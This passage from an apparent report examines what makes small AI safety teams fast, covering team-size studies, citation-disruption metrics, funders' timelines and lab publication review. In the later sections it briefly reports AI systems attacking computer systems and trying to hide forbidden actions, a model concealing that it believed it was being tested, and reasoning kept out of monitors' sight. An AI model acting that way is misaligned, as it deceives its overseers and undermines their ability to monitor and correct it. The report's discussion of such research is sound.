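If each person spends an hour a week coordinating with each colleague, output per person falls as soon as there are two people. But total output keeps rising until the team reaches about 20, and even a team of 30 gets more than twice as much done as a team of four. Coordination time alone therefore can't explain why a team of four would get more done than a team of 20, unless it is much higher than an hour per colleague. The two teams would get the same amount done at about an hour and three quarters per colleague, and everyone in the larger team would then spend 33 of their 40 hours coordinating. That may happen in some large organisations, but it is an extreme case.

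In the model, adding someone halfway through looks less worthwhile. A fifth person adds 32 useful hours a week to a team of four once they know the work. If training them takes all of one colleague's time for a month, as in Brooks's example, the team first loses 148 hours and doesn't recover them until almost nine weeks after the newcomer arrives. In a three-month project, anyone who joins after the first month barely makes up for the time lost to training.

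### What the model leaves out

Twenty people could split into five teams of four, with only the leads coordinating between teams. Each lead would lose another four hours a week, but the whole group would have 720 useful hours instead of the 420 it would have as one team. A frontier lab can organise its staff this way and spend as little time on coordination as an independent team, provided that the projects are separate enough that the teams don't need to work together.

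The model also depends on people being able to divide the work. In the discovery of emergent misalignment, each question depended on the answer to the one before, so another 18 people would have had little to do. When only one person can work at a time, progress depends on that person's useful hours, which are 37 a week in a team of four and 21 in a team of 20. A chain of steps that takes the small team four weeks would take the large team seven. This gives small teams an advantage in exploratory research, though a manager could remove most of it by excusing that person from meetings.

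Some tasks are too big for a small team, however good it is. Brooks's example is OS/360, an IBM operating system that took about 5,000 person-years. He calculates that ten programmers who each did the work of 49 ordinary ones would still have needed ten years. Most experiments in this report are tiny by comparison.

*The Mythical Man-Month* recommends Harlan Mills's idea of a "surgical team" as a way to add people without adding coordination. One person, the surgeon, designs and writes the program, and up to nine others support the surgeon by testing, building tools, editing and handling the money. If the supporters deal mainly with the surgeon, a team of ten has nine links between people instead of 45. A small safety team under a strong research lead works in a similar way and has the same weakness, which is that everyone may have to wait for the lead.

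*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical paper, predicts that the best team size will shrink as people use AI agents, because each person will produce more that every colleague has to fit into their own work.

### Measurements from open-source software

GitHub, a website where programmers share code, records who changed what and when, so researchers can use it to study how output per person varies with team size. Two groups from ETH Zurich have done this. Didier Sornette's group found that output per person rises as a team grows, but Ingo Scholtes's group found that it falls.

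Maillart and Sornette (2016) replied to Scholtes in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* that the disagreement came from the choice of projects. Scholtes's group had picked only projects with more than 50 developers, and productivity rises with team size only up to 30 to 50. Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested this explanation by applying each group's method to the other's projects. Sornette's method showed rising productivity in 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects, while Scholtes's method showed falling productivity in 130 of Sornette's 159. So the conclusion depended more on the method than on the projects.

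Gut and Goldman found a likely bias in each method. Sornette's group had apparently left out periods without a statistically significant trend, including many when a larger team produced little more than a smaller one. Scholtes's group had included the first days of each project, when a few people often upload code they wrote earlier, which makes a small team look enormously productive.

A larger study, which Scholtes co-authored, supports the view that productivity falls as teams grow. In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) selected 201 projects to cover team sizes from two to more than 1,700, and removed unusually large uploads. They estimate that doubling a team cuts output per person by 22 to 30% if the pattern of collaboration stays the same. Total output would still rise by 40 to 56%, so 20 people would produce between 2.2 and 2.8 times as much as four.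 The one-hour-per-colleague model, though crude, gives 2.8, which is at the top of that range.

Team size alone explained less than 15% of the variation in productivity. Among small teams, output per person varied by a factor of about 10,000. Someone choosing between a team of four and a team of six should probably worry more about who is on the team than about its size.

Headcounts can also be misleading. Gut and Goldman describe a study by Murić and colleagues of projects with fewer than 20 contributors, which used an "effective team size" instead. If *f* is each person's share of the work, the effective size is

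2^*H*, where *H* = −Σ *f* log₂ *f*

A team of eight people who contribute equally has an effective size of eight. If two of them do 40% of the work each and the other six share the rest, the effective size is about four. Projects in which a few people did most of the work were more productive. The emergent misalignment paper may have been such a case, since two of its eight authors mainly contributed to discussion.

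These studies measure productivity by counting changes to code, but a research team could have an excellent month while writing very little code. Many open-source contributors also come and go as they please. The studies are still a useful check on the idea that four people normally get more done than 20, and they don't support it.

### Do alignment researchers "stack"?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks alignment research is much harder to divide among people than ordinary work. Researchers "stack" if quadrupling a team of highly skilled people lets it finish in about a quarter of the time. Soares argues that alignment researchers mostly don't, because a newcomer with enough vision to lead usually starts a different line of research. For example, Soares sees no synergy between the research programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two early figures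 in the field, and doesn't think adding a third such researcher speeds up either of them.

Soares attributes this to the number of possible research directions. People need an intuition to make progress, few have a promising one, and two people rarely have the same one. Soares has tried several ways to get research leads to work in the same direction, and none succeeded. In a deliberately crude model, every lead's approach would work, but only after 30 years of study, so adding leads wouldn't produce a solution sooner.

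That model's result depends mostly on the 30-year figure, as several readers pointed out. One reader suggested treating the time as random, with an average of 30 years and the same chance of success in every year. If *n* leads work separately, the first success then comes after an average of 30/*n* years, or six years for five leads, which is the same as if their efforts had added up perfectly.

But an equal chance every year means that a lead is as likely to succeed in the first year as in the twentieth, which is hard to believe of a deep research problem. Another reader proposed that each approach needs some minimum time. If that minimum is ten years and the average is still 30, five leads need 10 + 20/5 = 14 years. Adding people then helps a lot, but it can never reduce the time below ten years.

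Other readers thought that most directions lead nowhere, so adding people raises the chance that somebody is on a good one. Researchers who fail also save time for later ones, who can read about the dead ends instead of exploring them. The field's habits may partly explain why researchers' work doesn't build on each other's. One reader complained that academics have to build on earlier work to get published, while alignment researchers on internet forums enjoy reinventing ideas and get rewarded for it.

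Soares's argument is more convincing for theoretical work than for the experiments small teams are known for. After the emergent misalignment paper, other groups built on the result within months, without sharing a grand vision with Evans. Soares also accepts that good support might make a lead about twice as fast, so the argument is mainly a reason not to put several leads on one project. A funder who accepts it would pay for several small teams with different ideas, expecting more chances of success but not much more speed from any one team.

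### Are small teams more original?

*Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. It found that small teams tend to introduce new directions, while large teams tend to develop existing ones.

They measured this with the disruption index, which depends on how later papers cite a paper and its references. Let *F* be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* the number that cite both the paper and at least one reference, and *R* the number that cite at least one reference but not the paper. Then

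*D* = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

The index runs from −1 to +1. A high score means later researchers cite the paper but not the work that came before it, and a low score means they cite both.

Suppose a paper has a single reference. Six later papers cite only that paper, two cite both it and the reference, and two cite only the reference. The index is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4, so the paper is somewhat disruptive.

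The 2017 preprint *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* reports that solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a highly cited paper, but 72% more likely to write a highly disruptive one. About two thirds of the effect of team size on disruption remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same author in teams of different sizes and controlled for topic, so differences between the people who choose small and large teams don't fully explain it.

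Two other findings in the preprint should make an AI safety funder cautious. The pattern held in 90% of disciplines, but the consistent exceptions were fields such as engineering and computing. Researchers in those fields publish mainly at conferences, and the data covered only journals. Among papers that acknowledged money from large government agencies, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may prefer safe proposals, or that teams may feel bound to the plan they submitted.

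### The dispute over the index

Huang and Xie (2026) argue in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that the result comes from the length of reference lists. Larger teams cite more papers, and each extra reference gives later papers another chance to lower the score.

Suppose the new paper in the example had also cited a standard methods paper. Three of the six papers that cited only the new paper also cite the methods paper, as do ten unrelated papers. *F* is then 3, *B* is 5 and *R* is 12, so the index falls from 0.4 to −0.1. The new paper now counts as developmental instead of disruptive, although the same later papers cite it.

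To see how much of this is automatic, Huang and Xie randomly shuffled the links between papers, which removes any real disruption. The disruption index still fell as reference lists got longer, by about 85% as much as before. In a separate test, they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of solo authors, and the index then rose with team size.

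A proposed alternative measure scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the scores. The example paper gets 0.4 against its original reference and 0.11 against the methods paper, so its average is 0.26. Across about 47 million papers, the average rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

Huang and Xie tested both measures on six collections of recognised breakthroughs, including Nobel Prize papers. A randomly chosen breakthrough scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary paper 94 to 98% of the time with their measure and 26 to 79% of the time with the standard index, compared with 50% by chance.

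Lingfei Wu, who co-wrote the 2019 study, replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026). They say that the new measure makes almost any important paper look disruptive. Their main example is a 1995 paper by Davis and colleagues, who made a Bose–Einstein condensate, an unusual state of matter, from sodium. Another group had just made the first such condensate, using rubidium. The sodium paper extended that discovery and contributed to a Nobel Prize. It scores −0.55 on the standard index but +0.61 on the new measure.

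This happens because obscure references count as much as famous ones. Suppose eight later papers cite a new paper, and six of them also cite its famous predecessor. Two more papers cite only the predecessor. The standard index and the average are then both −0.4. Adding two references that no other paper ever cites doesn't change the standard index, but the paper gets +1 against each of them, which raises its average to +0.53.

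A reference can produce a negative score only if it has more than half as many citations as the paper that cites it, and few references in Nobel-winning papers have that many. Lin and colleagues examined 511 Nobel papers. The standard index gave 107 of them negative scores, and the new index gave 106 of those positive scores.

Lin and colleagues also respond to the breakthrough test. In their sample, the standard index ranked Nobel papers above ordinary ones 78% of the time, and the new measure 97%. Ignoring the minus signs on the standard index raised its figure to 89%. So part of the new measure's success comes from telling important papers from unimportant ones, which doesn't require knowing whether they were disruptive.

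Finally, they analysed 9.4 million journal articles and found no consistent link between the standard index and the length of a paper's reference list. When they compared papers with equally long lists, those with several authors were still more likely than solo papers to fall in the most developmental 5%, especially those with ten or more authors.

Lin and colleagues seem right that the new measure confuses importance with disruption, which leaves little reason to believe larger teams are more disruptive. But their defence of the old finding is narrower than its title suggests, because their comparison shows that larger teams produce more strongly developmental papers, not that small teams produce more strongly disruptive ones. It also mainly compares solo authors with everyone else, whereas a funder in AI safety is more likely to be choosing between four people and 12.

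The 2017 preprint and Huang and Xie also both leave out papers that nobody has cited. In Huang and Xie's data, uncited papers make up 39% of solo papers, 20% of papers by four authors and under 15% of those by ten or more. Small teams' failures are therefore more likely to be left out, which creates survivorship bias.

### Originality isn't speed

None of these citation studies measures how fast a team works. They don't record when anyone had the idea, how many hours the work took or how long the result waited for publication, so a small team could have spent ten years on a very disruptive paper.

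The nearest thing to a measure of speed is how soon other researchers pay attention, and here small teams do worse. Wu and colleagues used a "sleeping beauty index", which is high when a paper gets few citations for years and then a burst of them. In the 2017 preprint, the average for solo authors and pairs was four times that for teams of ten. The 2019 abstract says that small teams' contributions succeed "further into the future—if at all". In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, Evans explains that small teams draw on older and less popular ideas, which others take longer to appreciate. (This is James Evans, a sociologist, not Owain Evans of Truthful AI.)

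How a team divides leadership may also affect how soon people notice its work. *Flat teams drive scientific innovation* compares flat teams, in which many members help lead the research, with tall ones, in which a few lead and the rest support them. Lead authors on tall teams were more productive, and their teams' work was cited more at first, but it was less novel and its influence didn't last as long. The study can't establish what caused these differences. If the pattern holds in AI safety, one strong lead could make a team faster but its discoveries less original.

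## Getting money quickly and with few conditions

A small independent team needs funding before it can start. Waiting for that funding is part of *W* in the formula for the time to a first result, and it can easily take longer than the experiments.

### Who pays small teams

Most private money for AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists roughly $550 million in grants for 2025, about $400 million of it from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving usually looks for grantees itself, and its average safety grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million, far more than three people need for a first project.

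Researchers without a reputation usually applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which was run by EA Funds. EA Funds reports that the fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. The managers decided in 2026 to close it. EA Funds has replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund, which started with only about $1 million.

Manifund, a non-profit, gives budgets to people who know the field and lets each of them make grants on their own. These "regrantors" include Neel Nanda, Ryan Kidd and Ethan Perez. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants between April 2025 and June 2026, totaling $2.0 million. More than half were for less than $10,000. One grant of $7,000 went to a project on emergent misalignment.

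The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Evaluators rate the applications, software combines their ratings based on how much Tallinn trusts each evaluator, and Tallinn can adjust the result. Half of the grants in SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* were for less than about $240,000.

Governments also fund outside teams. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened two schemes in 2025, the Alignment Project and the smaller Challenge Fund.

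| Funder | Usual grant | Who decides | Stated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | Under $150,000 | Full-time staff | No promise yet |
| Manifund | $5,000–$50,000 | One regrantor | Under a week from recommendation to payment |
| SFF | Around $240,000 | Evaluators and Tallinn | Six to eight months |
| Coefficient Giving | Around $1.8 million | An investigator and one other person | One to three months, then one or two weeks for approval |
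| AISI Alignment Project | £50,000–£1 million | AISI, partner funders and reviewers | Eight to ten weeks after the deadline |
| AISI Challenge Fund | £50,000–£200,000 | AISI | Up to ten weeks |

Funders' conditions differ even more than the time they take to decide. SFF labels nearly all its grants "general support", so a team can drop a research question without asking permission, though by default the team has to release its results and software openly. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, most grantees don't have to write formal reports, and the grant investigator typically checks in about every six months.

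UK AISI's terms are much stricter. Under *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, it pays monthly in arrears, subject to reports on progress against milestones, and checks a final report against the agreed outcomes. A team on these terms has to cover at least a month's salaries before any money arrives. It would also struggle to justify an experiment like Betley's on insecure code, which no sensible milestone plan would have included.

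### How long it takes in practice

Staff at EA Funds once calculated a median of 20 days to a decision, but they only counted applications from the previous 90 days, so any longer wait was left out. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund was unsure of its income and put on hold about 40% of the grants it would otherwise have made. One applicant had emailed twice in four months without a reply, and a fund manager apologised.

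The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is slow by design. Applications for its main 2026 round closed on 22 April, and in its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* it promised recommendations in September and payment by the end of the year. To cover the gap, SFF makes smaller "speculation grants", which usually arrive within a month of approval. These can matter more than the total award announced. In 2025 Palisade Research was awarded $1,133,000, but $205,000 of this was an earlier speculation grant and the other $928,000 was a matching pledge, which SFF pays only as other donors give. Timaeus's $276,000 award was also made up of an earlier speculation grant and a matching pledge.

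How quickly Coefficient Giving pays an approved grant depends heavily on who receives it. In 2024 the median wait between formal approval and payment was 22 days for individuals and American non-profits, 50 for American universities and 76 for universities elsewhere. Decisions have since become faster. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a $10 million grant approved 12 days after the first conversation. But the recipient, Jacob Tsimerman, is a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, so three unknown researchers should expect a longer investigation.

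Manifund can move money within a week, but only once a regrantor has agreed, and finding one may take much longer.

A funding scheme may also not run again as promised. More than 800 applicants competed for the Alignment Project's first round, and 60 got grants. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, UK AISI promised another round in summer 2026. It later wrote on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

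### One budget, two ways to pay for it

A university researcher would more often apply to a national funder. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) aims to answer most applicants within six months. For medical research, the Federation of American Scientists' *Enabling Faster Funding Timelines in the National Institutes of Health* describes a yearly cycle. Once funded, researchers can adjust details, but they generally need permission to change the project's aims or its lead. The university also charges indirect costs, a percentage added to the research budget to pay for buildings and administration.

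Suppose three people want to work for six months. The comparison below rests on these assumptions:

- The lead costs $10,000 a month and the other two cost $8,000 each, including taxes and benefits, wherever they work.
- Access to models and computing costs $4,000 a month.
- The independent team rents desks for $1,500 a month. A fiscal sponsor, meaning a charity that receives the grant and runs the payroll, keeps 10% of the total.
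- The university adds 55% for indirect costs, a normal rate for a large American research university.
- The private funder takes two months to investigate, ten days to approve and 22 days to pay, in line with Coefficient Giving's published times.
- The national funder takes six months to decide, and setting up the grant takes another two.

| | Private grant | National grant through a university |
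|---|---|---|
| Salaries | $156,000 | $156,000 |
| Models and computing | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Desks | $9,000 | Included in indirect costs |
| Sponsor's fee or indirect costs | $21,000 | $99,000 |
| Total | $210,000 | $279,000 |
| Share that reaches research | 86% | 65% |
| Delay before work starts | 13 weeks | 35 weeks |

The same $210,000 would pay for only four and a half months of this work at the university. Part of the difference comes from the funder's rules. Private funders often limit indirect costs, and Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* caps them at 10% of direct research costs, which would be $18,000 here. The university would then have to cover the rest from other funds or refuse the grant. The $99,000 does pay for lawyers, accountants and equipment that a team of three may end up needing.

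The wait for funding affects speed more. If the experiments take two weeks, the team gets its first result 15 weeks after applying to the private funder, or 37 weeks after applying to the national one. But a team that already has a general grant, or a professor with money left over, can start on a new idea the same morning, sooner than any application process would allow.

### Does fast money change the research?

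The best-known test of fast funding is Fast Grants, which the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, launched in spring 2020 to get money to Covid-19 researchers within days. Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) reports a survey of recipients. In it, 32% said the grant had sped up their work by a few months, and another 64% said the work wouldn't have happened without it. One example is SalivaDirect, a spit test developed at Yale by researchers who couldn't get money in time from their own School of Public Health.

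In the survey, 78% of recipients said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding however they liked. More than half said they spent over a quarter of their working time on grant applications.

These numbers come from about 80 people who had just received money from the organisation that surveyed them. Recipients can't really know what would have happened otherwise, and nobody asked the applicants who were turned down. Delays were also unusually harmful in a pandemic.

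The evidence on funding people instead of projects is stronger. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants. The institute supports scientists for years, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. Its scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and moved into newer topics. The comparison adjusts for their earlier records but can't fully rule out that the institute is good at spotting people who are about to do well.

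It also tests freedom and long funding together, while small safety teams often get freedom with very short funding. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) asked American academics how hypothetical grants of different sizes and lengths would change their research strategy. Longer grants made them more willing to take risks, but only if they already had tenure. Longer grants and larger grants both made academics care less about speed. Myers and Tham infer that much of the racing in science is for resources.

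Some of a small team's speed may come from being short of money. A team that needs a result before its grant runs out has good reason to hurry, but also to choose a safe question. A funder who wants speed and originality would do better to remove the wait for funding than to keep the team short of money.

### Short grants and few donors

In the worked example, a renewal would take 13 weeks, so the team would have to apply halfway through its six months. Coefficient Giving estimates that an applicant spends about 20 hours on an investigation, which is under 1% of the team's 3,120 working hours. The uncertainty is probably a bigger problem than the paperwork. EA Funds warns that people who can't get money in time may choose a PhD or a secure job instead, and a team of three can't easily replace a member who leaves with only a few months to go.

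Depending on one large funder carries a different risk. In February 2026 Coefficient Giving decided to close its forecasting fund while still reviewing applications to a public call. It continued the reviews but told applicants, in an update to its *Request for Proposals*, to expect fewer grants than it had announced.

Applying to several funders gives a team less protection than it seems to, because the funders overlap. Oliver Habryka, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, started *Lightcone Commons*, a platform that opened in 2026 and plans a funding round every three months. Its first round drew on money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund itself. A team whose ideas these few people dislike can apply to four funders and get much the same answer. Regrantors add some variety, though many of them know each other and work in the same organisations as the people they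 fund.

Small teams also face a shortage of grantmakers' time, which more money won't automatically solve. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues that most of the new money can't be spent until someone finds and checks good uses for it. A $50,000 grant is an unattractive use of a busy grantmaker's time. The Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing lead writes in *Closing the LTFF* that some of the most exciting grants, such as those to individuals, were legally complex and took disproportionate time, and that this began to affect which grants the fund would consider. Joining a fiscal sponsor before applying makes a team much easier to pay.

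### How past grants turned out

Funders have published few evaluations of their small grants. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked up what had become of 23 grants about two years later:

| Outcome | Grants |
|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 |
| As successful as expected | 5 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 |
| Too little information | 6 |

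At least 48% of the grants met expectations, or 65% of those Sempere could judge. That is a good record for speculative grants, but it is one person's quick assessment from public information. Many grantees have little presence online, so finding no results may mean they produced nothing or didn't post their work. The grants also funded many kinds of work, not only research teams.

The funds may not have better evidence in private than they publish. When *Review of Past Grants* criticised a $100,000 grant for a video game, a fund manager replied that nobody directing money toward the long-term future can offer analysis as rigorous as that of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities.

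National funders can also give money quickly, and one programme that did so had a more formal evaluation. For years, NSF staff could make small, fast awards for exploratory research. The Good Science Project describes a 2013 study by Caroline Wagner and Jeffrey Alexander, which found that about one in ten of these awards led to transformative results by a strict definition, and that staff used the awards less than the rules allowed.

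Manifund judges its programme mainly by its biggest successes. Its regrantors gave Timaeus $143,000 in 2023, when it was starting. Timaeus has since merged into Resolution, a new research organisation with a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* credits Timaeus with 20% of that grant, or $32 million. It divides this by the roughly $600,000 Timaeus raised in 2023 to get a 53-fold return. On that basis, the regrantors' $143,000 would be worth $7.6 million, more than they have given away in total.

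This calculation measures how much money Timaeus later attracted, not what its research achieved, and the 20% is a guess. It is also based on the most successful of more than 300 grants. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* argues that a few successes can prove the programme's value, because a few grants produce most of the benefit. If so, a donor needs to know how often such grants occur, and whether slower funders would have found the same teams a few months later.

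## Keeping research apart from product launches and company review

A team inside a frontier lab doesn't have to apply for a grant before it starts, because the company pays the salaries. The company also owns some of the best models in the world. But launching products and protecting the company's reputation can both take time away from research.

### Launches and reorganisations

Before a lab releases a model, its safety staff test what the model can do and how it behaves, and describe the results in a system card, a public report that accompanies the release. The launch date determines when this work has to happen, so staff who also do research have to put their research aside.

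David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October 2026, wrote the safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). That averages one every 15 weeks. The emergent misalignment team took up to 17 weeks from the first misaligned answer to a paper, so a project of that length at OpenAI would usually overlap with a launch.

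Suppose a researcher spends three weeks on a launch during a project that needs 12 weeks of work. The project then takes 15 weeks, 80% of which goes to research. The actual delay could be longer, because people need time to get back into a half-finished experiment, but it is still modest compared with the wait for a grant.

In an Atlantic essay quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Robinson writes that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking the care he thinks it needs. OpenAI replied that it is tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. Neither was discussing how fast safety researchers get results. Robinson also led transparency work, which is more closely tied to launches than most research is.

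A launch can also leave too little time for testing. Fortune (2024) reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its release. That takes little time away from research, but it isn't long enough to find much. But testing before a launch can have a direct effect that few papers have. OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026 after the model failed the company's safety tests.

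Reorganisations can disrupt research too. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president in July 2026, as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team and moved the staff to other teams. Working more closely with the people who train the models might speed up a safety project, but the research lead may lose the power to decide what the team works on. An independent lead normally keeps that power until the money runs out.

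Safety researchers also share computing power with the people who build the products. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, wrote when he left in May 2024 that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough of it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, from December 2025, reports that some company employees say they have little more access to models than academics do. Labs rarely publish how they divide their computing power, so outsiders can't tell how long a typical safety researcher waits for it.

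Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that he was "relatively well-insulated" from OpenAI's commercial side, but he thinks this would probably be harder now.

### Getting permission to publish

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed current and former staff, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, papers that might help competitors now face a stricter review, and some researchers can publish only after a delay or not at all. A summary on the blog joshuaberkowitz.us mentions a possible six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and says researchers have to convince several people that a paper deserves publication. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* describes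 claims that the company held back work that made Google's models look weak and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. All three articles rely on the same Financial Times report, so they don't confirm each other.

Emergent misalignment was a weakness in an OpenAI model. If a DeepMind team had found it and faced a six-month embargo, the paper would have come out in late August 2025 instead of February. Other groups had already built on the paper by August. The embargo might not have applied, though, since a safety paper may not count as strategic.

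DeepMind defends the rules by saying that researchers learn from them early which work they can publish, so they waste less effort. It also says it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously to Transformer, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who reviewed papers and blog posts. He said most of their comments were about how the work would look, not whether it was right. This affects which projects people take on, he said, because nobody wants to spend months on something they can't publish.

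DeepMind and this critic agree that review changes what researchers choose to study, but disagree about whether that is good. If they are right that it does, publication dates understate how much review holds back research, because they leave out projects that nobody starts.

The best-known dispute at OpenAI concerned economic research. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in September 2025 after becoming frustrated with limits on publishing. In his farewell message, quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, he wrote that the team was under pressure to act as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. At least one colleague also left, according to Futurism reporter Landymore. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources who spoke to WIRED. Research on job losses isn't safety research, but like safety research, it can produce honest results that embarrass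 the company.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. The company said an investigation found they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers defended themselves in a public letter and warned that their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, as CBS News reports in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The dispute wasn't about approving a paper, but it could still slow publication, because people who are unsure what they may share will probably ask first.

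Companies were reviewing their researchers' papers before the race to sell chatbots began. In December 2020 Reuters reported on Google's extra checks for papers on "sensitive topics" (Insurance Journal republished the article). One paper was about aligning recommender systems, which choose what to show people online, with human values. Its final version said that these systems can promote "accurate information", replacing a warning about political polarization. An unnamed source said that company reviewers had also asked for a softer reference to mistakes by Google Translate. Edits like these take little time, so a paper can come out quickly and still have lost some of its content.

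Some review is worth the wait. A paper that explains how to get past a model's safeguards could help criminals, and a security specialist may notice this risk when the researchers don't. An independent team has to find its own specialist or work without one.

### What a lab team can do

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) is a good example of research that is much easier to do inside a lab. It presents a method for translating a model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes while processing text, into ordinary language. The method starts with two copies of the model. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the original numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the description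 has to preserve useful information.

Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. An outside team couldn't have done this because it had no access to the unreleased model or its activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained versions for popular open models, so outsiders can use the method on those models but not on Claude. The paper has 20 authors, but three share first authorship, so the core group may have been as small as many independent teams.

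Lab teams can also study users on a scale that outsiders can't easily match. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page describes a study with nearly 81,000 participants. The team says its findings lead to changes in Claude's behaviour and the company's products. It also shares a dataset with outside researchers.

Lab teams can publish informally too. Anthropic's alignment team has its own blog, and its interpretability team posts early results that it asks readers to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. In *Circuits Updates* in October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented an improved tool for reading which concepts a model represents partway through its computation, and released the code. The tool came from a project in a fellowship that Anthropic runs.

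Google DeepMind's interpretability team posts progress updates, including negative results, on the forum LessWrong. Its post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), whose eight authors include Neel Nanda, appeared eight months after the Financial Times report, so DeepMind's rules haven't stopped its safety staff from posting there. Readers can't tell from the posts how long approval took or what the team decided not to write.

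### Do a company's needs slow research or focus it?

Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly on a long-term plan to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts. In a 2025 essay, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped that people would gain this kind of understanding before AI reaches "an overwhelming level of power". But in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now focuses more on research that can help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

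One reason is that the usual ways of catching bad behaviour may be becoming less effective. They rely on reading what a model writes, including its reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The team has put a lot of work into finding out why.

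Some of this looks like the interruption that independent researchers want to avoid. Incidents at the company are hard to plan for, and investigating them leaves less time for long-term work. But they also give the team real cases to explain and colleagues who urgently need the answer. Lindsey also says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to get, so the company's needs may not be the main cause of the change.

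DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. It moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help solve directly, and chose them partly by what it could do better than others. Both companies may have put similar pressure on their researchers, or both teams may have learned that the old plan was too hard. Knowing whether independent interpretability teams made the same change over the same period would help distinguish between these explanations.

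Eighteen months is also a long time for an independent team. A team on a six-month grant may be less free to pursue a slow idea than Anthropic's team is after the change.

A company can also speed up research by setting a clear target. In February 2026 Anthropic gave itself until 1 January 2027 to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the completion date as 6 October, so the work took about 33 weeks instead of the planned 45. Anthropic set the deadline and judged the result itself, so finishing early may only mean that the deadline was generous. But it had said that progress on this research problem might be hard to predict, and it had people ready to use the result.

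The company's needs probably speed up work on problems it already has and slow down other work. That tradeoff suits monitoring today's models, but not finding surprises like emergent misalignment.

### How independent are independent teams?

An independent team that uses a lab's API still has to follow the lab's rules. Providers generally forbid harmful uses, and a safety experiment can look like one. Betley's team had no product launches to worry about, but OpenAI's system rejected his first insecure-code file.

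Labs also provide mentors and money. Perez and Nanda, for example, both work at labs while supervising outsiders and recommending grants. A paper co-authored by a lab employee may need that lab's approval, so a team that accepts help can become subject to publication review again.

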